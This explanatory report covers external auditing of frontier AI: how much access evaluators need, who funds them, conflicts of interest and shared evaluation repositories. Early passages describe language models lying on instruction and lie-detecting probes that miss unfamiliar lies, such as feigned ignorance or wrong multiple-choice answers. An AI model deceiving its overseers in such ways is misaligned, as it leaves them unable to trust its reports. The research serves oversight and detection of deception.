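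The manipulation task used 1,500 classifiers and a simulated dishonest developer. When the auditor asked for a model's response to one input, the developer reported its response to a different input, which the model had put in the opposite category with similar confidence. An auditor who saw only the reported category did no better than chance, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the hidden layer nearest the input helped noticeably, plausibly because that layer keeps information about the input that later layers lose. In a cruder version, the developer did not match the model's confidence, and an auditor could detect the manipulation from the raw score alone almost every time. The access an auditor needs therefore depends partly on how carefully the developer disguises the manipulation.

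The researchers tested lie detection on four openly available language models (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen) with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked each model whether a simple statement was true, and a separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. Adding access to one hidden layer gave the probe nearly all the benefit that access could provide.

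The last two tasks use a score called AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more queries | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error; lower is better) | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with probes of 10,000 parameters or more | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
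| Manipulated answers (AUROC) | Rises by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Adds at most 0.035 |

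With Mistral, an auditor could sometimes make up for less access with more queries. Using the largest probe, an auditor who had one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.849. An auditor with grey-box access, who saw only the replies and a summary of their word probabilities, scored 0.856 with 1,000 transcripts. These are averages over 64 runs and the difference is too small to matter, so ten times as many transcripts made up for the missing layer. With the text of the replies alone, even 3,000 transcripts gave only 0.798, so the auditor still needed grey-box access. An auditor with both the hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.961, higher than any auditor in the study scored without the layer, regardless of the number of queries.

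On Qwen, more transcripts did not make up for less access. An auditor with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scored 0.983, which means it ranked about one pair in sixty the wrong way round. An auditor with word probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored only 0.884, or about one pair in nine. A rule based on Mistral would therefore require too little access to Qwen, and an evaluator cannot know in advance which of the two a new model resembles.

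The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie that were absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on three others, such as falsely claiming not to know an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. When models lied by picking a wrong multiple-choice answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored no better than chance, and they did slightly better with word probabilities alone than with all the hidden layers. The researchers suspect that the richer information let the probes fit too closely to the lies in their training data. An evaluator with full access to a model might therefore still miss a new form of deception.

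The fairness result would be a weak reason for a developer to refuse access to a frontier model. Each small classifier takes five numbers as input and has fewer than 900 parameters, while the probes used to simulate an auditor had up to 200,000 for each level of access. A frontier model would instead be far more complex than its auditor. A small classifier also cannot recognise an audit or plan around it, so testing one provides no evidence about the behaviour that most worries Apollo.

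The four language models are a closer match, but in the main test they lied about simple facts because they were told to, and the researchers knew which replies were lies. An evaluator looking for scheming rarely has labelled examples of it. The study also leaves out weights, training data, company documents and the freedom to choose each query based on the last answer, so it cannot show how much Apollo loses when OpenAI withholds a training record.

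Goyal and colleagues' recommendation that contracts and rules set access, queries and computing power together for each type of audit seems sound. A cap on queries could harm a fairness audit more than a refusal to reveal the model's internals, and auditors with no special relationship to the developer could do much of the fairness auditing.

### The conclusions each assurance level permits

Brundage and colleagues ask what a reader may safely conclude from an audit, and they define four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. At this level, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about one system. For example, they might conclude that a model attempted no sabotage in their tests, provided that the company supplied the right model and described its safeguards accurately.

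AAL-2 requires auditors to use more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements. They can then draw some conclusions about risks across the company, for example whether staff apply the safeguards when they use unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-3, auditors would make still fewer assumptions and examine a wider range of systems and decision-making processes. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at AAL-4.

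Auditors may need access to model internals, training processes, staff interviews, governance records and records of how the company allocates its computing power. Testing a model cannot replace some of this evidence. Computing records, for instance, could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned.

Apollo's assignment at OpenAI is hard to place on the scale because it examines a few questions in depth and leaves out most of the company. Apollo could reach a well-supported conclusion about one training run and still be unable to say much about the organisation. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the whole from a part.

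They also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because an update to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. A month of deep access therefore supports a conclusion about that month. To keep the conclusion current, auditors would need to monitor fast-changing parts of the system automatically and return after major releases or incidents.

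There seems to be no experiment like Goyal and colleagues' for interviews or governance records. The levels rest largely on judgement and on practice in other industries. This is a reasonable basis for a first version, but it doesn't show how much each extra document adds to an assessment.

### The case for limits

Developers have good reasons to refuse some of this access. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary queries can let someone infer a model's characteristics, extract its training data, train an imitation of it or bypass its safeguards. White-box access is riskier, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's controls. Logs and training data may also contain personal information about people who never agreed to let an outside evaluator read it.

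Some findings are dangerous to share. When Goyal and colleagues printed examples from their lie-detection data, they removed the questions about weapons and cyberattacks. If an evaluator finds a reliable way past a biological safeguard, an attacker could use the write-up as instructions, and the risk of a leak grows with every person who reads it.

Apollo Research distinguishes two kinds of trade secret that need different protection. Diffuse secrets, such as training data or a model's raw reasoning, are valuable to a competitor only in bulk. A developer can keep them on machines it controls, let evaluators do their analysis there and restrict how much data leaves, which makes it impractical to copy enough to be useful. Concentrated secrets, such as an improvement to a training algorithm, fit into a few sentences. Network controls can't stop an evaluator who has understood one from sharing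 it, so developers have to rely on confidentiality agreements.

These agreements work reasonably well elsewhere. Financial auditors see unpublished company information, and chip manufacturers handle the designs of competing clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest stricter terms for the most sensitive material, which only some members of the audit team would see, on site and under a restrictive agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse documents that are too sensitive to share directly. That would keep the documents secret, but the auditors would have to trust the summary and whoever supplied the model that wrote it.

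Evaluators could also send their methods to the developer instead of receiving the data. In one of Apollo Research's proposals, evaluators write instructions that tell a model to look for, say, signs of scheming in the training records, and the developer runs the search and returns only the scores. Apollo expects that evaluators would still need some raw examples to improve the instructions, perhaps only the highest-scoring ones. They would also have to trust that the developer searched the complete records.

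Cost and delay are weaker objections to inspecting training than to testing before release. Testing the final model can delay a launch, but evaluators can study a training run while it is under way, so Apollo does not expect such work to slow releases.

A less obvious drawback of a secure environment run by the developer is that it can expose the evaluators' secrets. These are above all the test questions that evaluators hold back to keep their results valid, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. If the developer runs those tests on its own machines, it may see the questions and could train its next model on them. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) likewise look for safeguards for remote evaluation that protect the evaluators as well as the developer's data. Evaluators may also want to keep their lines of inquiry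 private. At OpenAI, Apollo's researchers have to send follow-up questions about confidential information through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), so OpenAI can see which suspicions they are pursuing before they have reached a conclusion.

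## Who pays evaluators and what makes them independent

An evaluator with good access may find a serious problem but understate it because its income depends on someone who would prefer a milder report. The money for an AI safety assessment can come from the developer, a philanthropy, the state or a pooled fund with many contributors, and the source largely determines whom the evaluator has most reason not to upset.

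### Four sources of money

When a developer pays its evaluator, the evaluator's main worry is winning the next contract. The developer can hire someone else next time, so it need not ask for a favourable report. An evaluator known for leniency may also attract other clients. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that many evaluators are small and could come to rely on regular contracts from one company. They cite Enron, the American company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

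According to AFP, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work because it is urgent, but believes that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Until better funding sources exist, Anthropic plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

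An evaluator funded by philanthropic donations doesn't depend on the developer for its budget. METR is funded this way, so no AI company can punish it by cancelling a fee. A company can still stop inviting it, as METR's researchers knew when they drafted the Hugging Face report. The evaluator also becomes dependent on its donors, who may lose interest or have investments of their own. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropic money too unpredictable and too scarce to support a larger field.

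State funding pays evaluators regardless of what the developer thinks of their findings. But they then answer to a government, and a government that hopes to attract AI investment may not welcome an alarming report about a domestic company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence.

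With pooled funding, no single contributor can cut off an evaluator, but whoever runs the pool can. If developers controlled its board, they could favour lenient evaluators for the whole industry. Koivula and Tlaie would let the developers' Frontier Model Forum start the fund, but they want an independent nonprofit to administer it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would choose the evaluators as well as pay them. If developers kept that choice, evaluators would still have a reason to please them.

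### The dispute over METR

METR says it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports further personal ties. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some critics also object to METR staff's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers where they do the most good and has funded much AI safety work.

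A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people who have worked at the leading developers are well suited to evaluating their models.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces connections among the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members, AI companies and charities. It repeatedly finds that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an environmental watchdog with similar ties to oil companies. He also criticizes METR under its own conflict-of-interest policy, whose test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

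METR's refusal of company money is a good answer to the charge that developers buy its conclusions, but it doesn't address Bak-Coleman's point about donors. A donor's shareholding is probably a weaker influence than a client's fee, because the donor would have to care more about the share price than about the purpose of the gift, and METR's staff would have to know it. Curi reports no finding that METR softened because of its ties, and Bak-Coleman says his concern is the structure and public trust in it, whatever the individuals intend. The ties may matter most when METR compares companies. A reader could fairly wonder whether an evaluator with friends at Anthropic would judge OpenAI by the same standard, and METR could answer that best by letting an unconnected evaluator repeat some of its tests.

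### The open letter's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture. The first of the letter's five conditions requires evaluators to be meaningfully independent of AI companies and keep full editorial control. Accenture fails one part of this condition, the ban on "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use its Claude models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, adds that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A harsh report on Claude would therefore damage a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients, and this conflict would remain even if a pooled fund paid for the evaluation.

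Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test of independence, which is that evaluators should not hold equity in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is probably large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, but Faculty, the unit doing the work, might find that harder.

The same update announced that a METR team had begun work inside Anthropic, on terms much closer to the letter's conditions. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing what was removed. Most evaluators will not start with these rights under the three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval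 to publish, so they lack full editorial control. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publication rights and the most access. Anthropic says its other evaluators, including Accenture, have more limited access and publication rights than METR.

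The second condition is that developers embed several organisations with different expertise and encourage them to report where they disagree. Both companies have recruited several. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face, while OpenAI signed with four evaluators in November. It will be easier to judge whether the evaluators can report disagreements once more than one has reported on the same question.

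The letter's third condition, transparency, allows redactions only through a time-limited process and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's November terms are stricter, because the limits on Apollo's use of staff statements and on Transluce's results apply even to material that contains no secrets. The letter also calls for prompt, unfiltered communication between evaluators and the company's board, which would let evaluators report findings that management wanted to suppress.

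The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR's funding meets this condition when it evaluates Anthropic, because the money does not come from Anthropic. Accenture's funding does not meet it unless its contract guarantees payment regardless of its findings.

The fifth condition is that evaluators have access equivalent to that of the developer's own senior risk assessors. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The letter makes an exception for data belonging to customers and other third parties but not for architecture, so Anthropic falls slightly short of the condition unless its own risk assessors also work without architectural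 information.

### What AEF-1 leaves out

The letter gives the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to formalise such conditions. Bak-Coleman quotes two of its independence requirements: the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. One question on its checklist is whether evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

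He objects that this question misses people who have just left a developer, have recently finished consulting for one or are negotiating a job with one. When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR could still answer "No" to the question. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, credited a researcher who had recently left that company, and the report's checklist doesn't mention his previous job. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

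Bak-Coleman's criticism of the checklist is fair, but he is a little hard on the standard as a whole, because its general duty to disclose relevant conflicts seems to cover a job offer. His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures page, so METR apparently reported something the checklist does not cover. The checklist's question could easily be extended to cover several years, but excluding everyone with a recent tie would be much harder in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors.

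Another gap is that AEF-1 forbids control by the developer under assessment but, on Bak-Coleman's reading, does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI's models. If Anthropic still holds that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would allow the work to continue. The open letter is stricter because it excludes ownership by any frontier AI company, though it does not say how large a stake counts. When the two American heart associations write medical guidelines, they compromise by letting experts with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

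### The Gujarat experiment

Rules and disclosures may do little if the audited company still chooses and pays its auditor. The best evidence comes from a two-year study of factories in Gujarat, India, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues conducted with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. The system had many of the usual safeguards. The regulator certified audit teams, limited each to 15 plants a year and could strike off those that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, considerably less than a full set of measurements cost at a typical plant, so some auditors were evidently not taking all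 the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a new scheme and left 240 under the old rules. Under the new scheme, they assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings in unannounced visits called back-checks, which the auditors knew might happen. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

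The researchers also commissioned back-checks at some plants that had stayed in the old system, to see how honest it was. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just under it. Under the new scheme, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come simply from the scheme attracting more honest firms.

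Plants under the new scheme also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Honest audits gave the regulator evidence it could act on, and Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

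The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The researchers explain why each part probably needs the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements.

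### Credit ratings and the PCAOB levy

Borrowers usually pay the credit rating agencies that estimate how likely they are to repay their debts. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This would be expected if the fear of losing clients affected the ratings, though it is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment. In 2008, rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. A borrower could then no longer withhold the fee for a bad rating, but it could still hire a different agency next time.

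In American financial auditing, a compulsory levy pays for the oversight of auditors but not for audits. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides which firms may audit listed companies, investigates those firms and can fine them. Listed companies fund the PCAOB through an annual fee based on their market value, so an audit firm cannot weaken its overseer by withholding money. Each company still chooses its auditor and pays it directly. Three former heads of the US stock market regulator supported a rule that would have forced companies to change auditors periodically, but the final law did not include it.

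Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which could catch careless or dishonest evaluators and withdraw their accreditation. But under a PCAOB-style levy alone, Anthropic would still choose and pay Accenture. To copy the Gujarat reform, the levy would also have to fund the assessments, and someone other than the developer would have to assign the evaluators.

### A levy and random assignment for AI

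The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect an industry fee and assign auditors to audits as a neutral intermediary. The fee would be opt-in, so a developer that disliked its assigned auditor could leave the scheme, and the clearinghouse itself would have to worry about losing clients. A compulsory levy would avoid that problem but would need legislation.

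Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. On their 2025 figures, each leading company would contribute between $10 million and $50 million, similar to what a large American corporation pays for its financial audit. The formula would need adjusting for developers that rent their computing power, since rent is not capital spending. The rate may also be too low. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, four times the largest contribution in their estimate.

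By a rough calculation, a field of a few hundred specialists could supply enough people for these assessments, although many of them already have other work. Suppose five developers each need four assessments a year, one each for biological misuse, cyberattacks, scheming and internal monitoring. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months. If each assessment takes as much work, the twenty would need 40 person-years. Repeating a fifth of them in full as back-checks would add eight, for a total of 48.

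Finding a suitable evaluator for each assessment would be harder. Gujarat's experiment used only 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, similar to the few dozen organisations that assess AI safety worldwide. But any certified firm could measure the smoke and wastewater of any plant in the study, whereas a biosecurity group cannot take over an investigation of scheming, so the clearinghouse would have to draw evaluators separately for each subject. If four organisations can investigate scheming, one may have a commercial partnership with the developer and another may have just hired from the developer's safety team, so the clearinghouse would exclude both. A third may be working inside a competitor, and the exclusivity rule that companies and evaluators have discussed might exclude it too. That would leave one organisation, so the clearinghouse could not assign the assessment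 at random or find another evaluator for the back-check.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules make random assignment harder while there are few evaluators. Rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend, also has a drawback, because each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. In Gujarat, an auditor spent about a day at a plant on each of three visits, whereas the Hugging Face investigators at OpenAI were still correcting a basic misunderstanding on their third visit.

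Back-checks are also harder to adapt to AI. An engineering college could remeasure a chimney about ten days after the auditor and compare the numbers. An AI back-checker would need the same model version and the same access as the first evaluator. Many conclusions, such as a judgement that safeguards would probably detect sabotage, have no single number to compare. A bonus for accuracy could encourage evaluators to agree with each other when they should be looking for something new.

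The Gujarat colleges were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they never competed with the auditors they checked. Government institutes could check AI auditors in the same way if developers gave them the access they need. The clearinghouse could also let consortia enter the draw, since Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations combine their expertise when none has enough alone.

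A scheme could begin with assessments that many evaluators can do and a second team can repeat, such as standard tests of fairness or of resistance to known forms of misuse. For other assessments, developers might prefer to keep choosing their evaluators and accept random back-checks in return. That would require fewer qualified organisations, but by Duflo and colleagues' reasoning it would also do less good, because evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

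## Who keeps the shared tests, tools and records

A second team can repeat an assessment only if it can get the first team's test, the software that ran it and the original results. An assessment repository is a common store for such material. None seems to exist for confidential audits of frontier models, but researchers, governments and developers already run stores of tests, scores, incident reports and registrations. The rules of these stores give a fair idea of how much whoever runs a store can influence what everyone else knows.

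### What a repository's keeper can do

Running a repository involves six operations, and different people could hold the permission for each.

| Operation | Who could hold the permission | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit: adding a record | The developer, the evaluator or anyone | A developer leaves out bad results; an outsider submits careless or invented ones |
| Checking: deciding whether a record is acceptable | Software, the keeper's staff or independent reviewers | Software accepts a false score in the right format; staff use a technicality to delay an embarrassing report |
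| Search: finding records | The public, registered researchers or members only | Two names for one model split its history; a keeper who logs searches tells a developer which of its models a journalist is looking into |
| Release: deciding how much each reader sees | The developer, the evaluator or the keeper | The public learns of a serious finding only after the launch; an attacker gets a working method |
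| Correction: changing a record | The depositor or the keeper | A developer quietly improves an old result; a keeper leaves a false accusation standing |
| Deletion: removing a record | The depositor, the keeper or a court | An adverse finding vanishes, and nobody can check later work that relied on it |

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one working repository handles most of this. The repository, also called Every Eval Ever, is the shared results format and database of the EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation. In early May it held more than 200,000 results, covering about 22,000 models and 2,300 benchmarks (standard tests that produce a score).

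Anyone can submit a result, including one copied from a paper or a leaderboard, and the record can state whether the model's developer, a third party or the contributor ran the test. Software checks the format and warns of likely duplicates, and then a core maintainer reviews the submission. The checks are deliberately lenient about missing details. In 98% of the rows, a reader cannot tell which platform ran the model. A stricter rule would have excluded most of what researchers have published, but without these details users have to guess why two scores for the same model differ.

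Once the maintainers accept a record, nobody may change it. A correction is a new record linked to the old one, and a retracted record stays in place with a label and a short reason, so researchers can still check studies that used it. If a developer contests a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed and invite a new test. They do not decide which of two valid runs is right, though they have the final say on contested decisions about the project. Batzner and colleagues offer the correction rules as a proposal because nobody had yet disputed a contribution, so nobody knows how well the rules would work if a company with a launch at stake contested a result.

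Permanent records suit public scores better than confidential audits. If an audit report accidentally includes someone's medical data or a working method for bypassing a safeguard, the keeper must be able to delete it completely. The keeper could leave a public notice of who asked for the deletion, when and why, so that readers know something was removed.

### The tools and databases that exist

| Resource | Keeper | Contents | Access |
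|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect and Inspect Evals | The UK's AISI, with outside contributors | Testing software and a collection of ready-made tests | Anyone can use and copy them; maintainers decide which contributions to accept |
| AI Incident Database | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Reports of harm, largely from the news | Anyone can read and submit; editors decide what to include |
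| Every Eval Ever | The EvalEval coalition, on Hugging Face's servers | Scores, test settings and sometimes individual answers | Anyone can read and submit; maintainers decide what to include |
| Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing | The Forum, for companies that signed its agreement | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Signatories |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | The European Commission | Registrations of systems, for example in hiring and credit scoring | Largely public, with a closed section for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control |

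AISI has little power to exclude anyone from Inspect, because users can copy the software and continue without AISI. But the people who maintain testing software still influence results. Batzner and colleagues cite the language model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a well-known knowledge test with one testing program and 48.8 with another. When they reran a different benchmark, an update to a common data-handling library caused the same instructions to select a completely different set of 1,000 examples. Every Eval Ever converts logs from Inspect and two other testing programs into one format, which makes such differences easier to spot.

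The AI Incident Database depends on someone making an incident public, while the Frontier Model Forum handles information that companies want to keep from the public but may need to tell each other. In March 2025 the Forum's member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to its *FMF Information Sharing*. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says the last category covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The agreement is voluntary, and a year later the Forum's *Progress Update* still described an exchange among signatories.

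Such a channel makes sense because a company that discovers a new jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) can warn its competitors without telling attackers, much as nuclear operators exchange confidential reports. The Forum's stated mandate is to connect industry, civil society and government, but the 2025 agreement is between companies. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole (2026), confirmed in testimony in June that it keeps a private channel alongside its public website. In a May brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggested that developers could also brief governments informally about early findings, on mutually agreed terms, and asked for clearer legal frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. An evaluator outside the channel could spend a month looking for a weakness and have no obvious way to find out whether a company already knew about it.

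Companies also supply the information about themselves in the EU database, but they are legally required to do so. Under *Article 71* of the EU's AI Act, providers enter the data on their own systems, public authorities that use such systems enter theirs, and the Commission sets the database's specifications. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed to end registration for systems that work in a sensitive area but that their provider considers not to be high-risk. The proposal would have removed the entries outsiders have most reason to check, since a provider can avoid the stricter rules by judging its own system not to be high-risk. Parliament and the Council seem to have resisted, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*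 describes a registration duty in the deal of 7 May. The Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

When companies must register is less clear. Lawmakers have apparently postponed registration to the second half of 2027, according to press coverage collected in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*. But they left a separate article on the duty to register unchanged, which could mean that companies have had to register since 2 August 2026. Even if the database were complete, members of the public would learn little from it about how police forces and border agencies use AI, because they cannot read the section on those uses.

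### Selective deposit

A repository can mislead its readers even if every record in it is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and four are adverse. If the repository holds all ten, readers see an adverse rate of 40%. If the companies control what is deposited and withhold three of the adverse reports, the repository holds seven assessments, one of them adverse, and the rate falls to 14%.

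If *a* of *n* assessments are adverse and companies withhold *w* of the adverse ones, the visible adverse rate is (*a* − *w*)/(*n* − *w*). For example, if four of ten assessments are adverse and three of those are withheld, the visible rate falls from 40% to about 14%. Better checking of the remaining seven would not correct this, because nothing is wrong with them. The arrangement also puts candid companies at a disadvantage, since a company that deposited all ten of its assessments would look nearly three times as risky as a competitor with the same results that withheld three adverse ones.

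The simplest remedy is to register each assessment when the parties sign the contract, before anyone knows the result, as clinical trial registries do for medical studies. Readers of the invented repository would then see ten registrations and seven reports, and could work out that the true rate of adverse results lies between 10%, if none of the missing reports is adverse, and 40%, if all three are. That range is wide, but the companies would have to expect questions about the missing reports. A developer could still test its model privately first and register only the assessments it expected to pass.

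Databases that accept submissions from anyone have their own bias, because volunteers record what interests them. Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems in their database. A model may have a short list of recorded failures only because few people have tested it.

### OpenAI's control of FrontierMath

Controlling a test can be as valuable to a developer as controlling the results. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It measures capability and does not directly concern safety, but the same questions about who holds the answers would apply to a test of dangerous knowledge.

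In January 2025 it became public that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 core problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark that would test OpenAI's own models. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems and has both the questions and the solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else, including a competitor that suspects an error in the test.

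Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Epoch says the contract did not stop it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it should have done so more systematically. In an earlier reply to the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said the contract had limited what it could say and that it should have insisted on openness with contributors. The two statements are compatible if Epoch could mention a sponsor but not name it.

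The same reply disclosed that OpenAI's commitment not to train models on the problems was only verbal. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld set. None of these accounts contains evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with the answers could benefit without training on them, for example by checking several versions of a model against the answers and releasing the best.

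The withheld set is a good but limited safeguard. OpenAI still receives the 50 questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them. A score based on 50 problems is also imprecise. If a model solves a quarter of them, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way. Epoch promised that future contributors would learn about funding and data access before taking part. It also says it approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI, so a fully independent FrontierMath might have been smaller or not existed at all.

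### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models and picks the better answer. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the votes into scores that account for the strength of each opponent. A 100-point lead over another model means a model should win about 64% of their contests. Arena measures what people like, which is a poor guide to safety, but it is among the most influential shared tests in AI, and the dispute about it is unusually well documented.

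In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million contests and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of a model at once, and that only the released version's score became public. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that the lead researchers work at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after Cohere's model appeared in fewer contests than they expected.

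Private testing can inflate a score because every score includes some luck. If a company enters several versions and publishes the highest score, that score will on average be higher than a typical version's. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two versions that did differ scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

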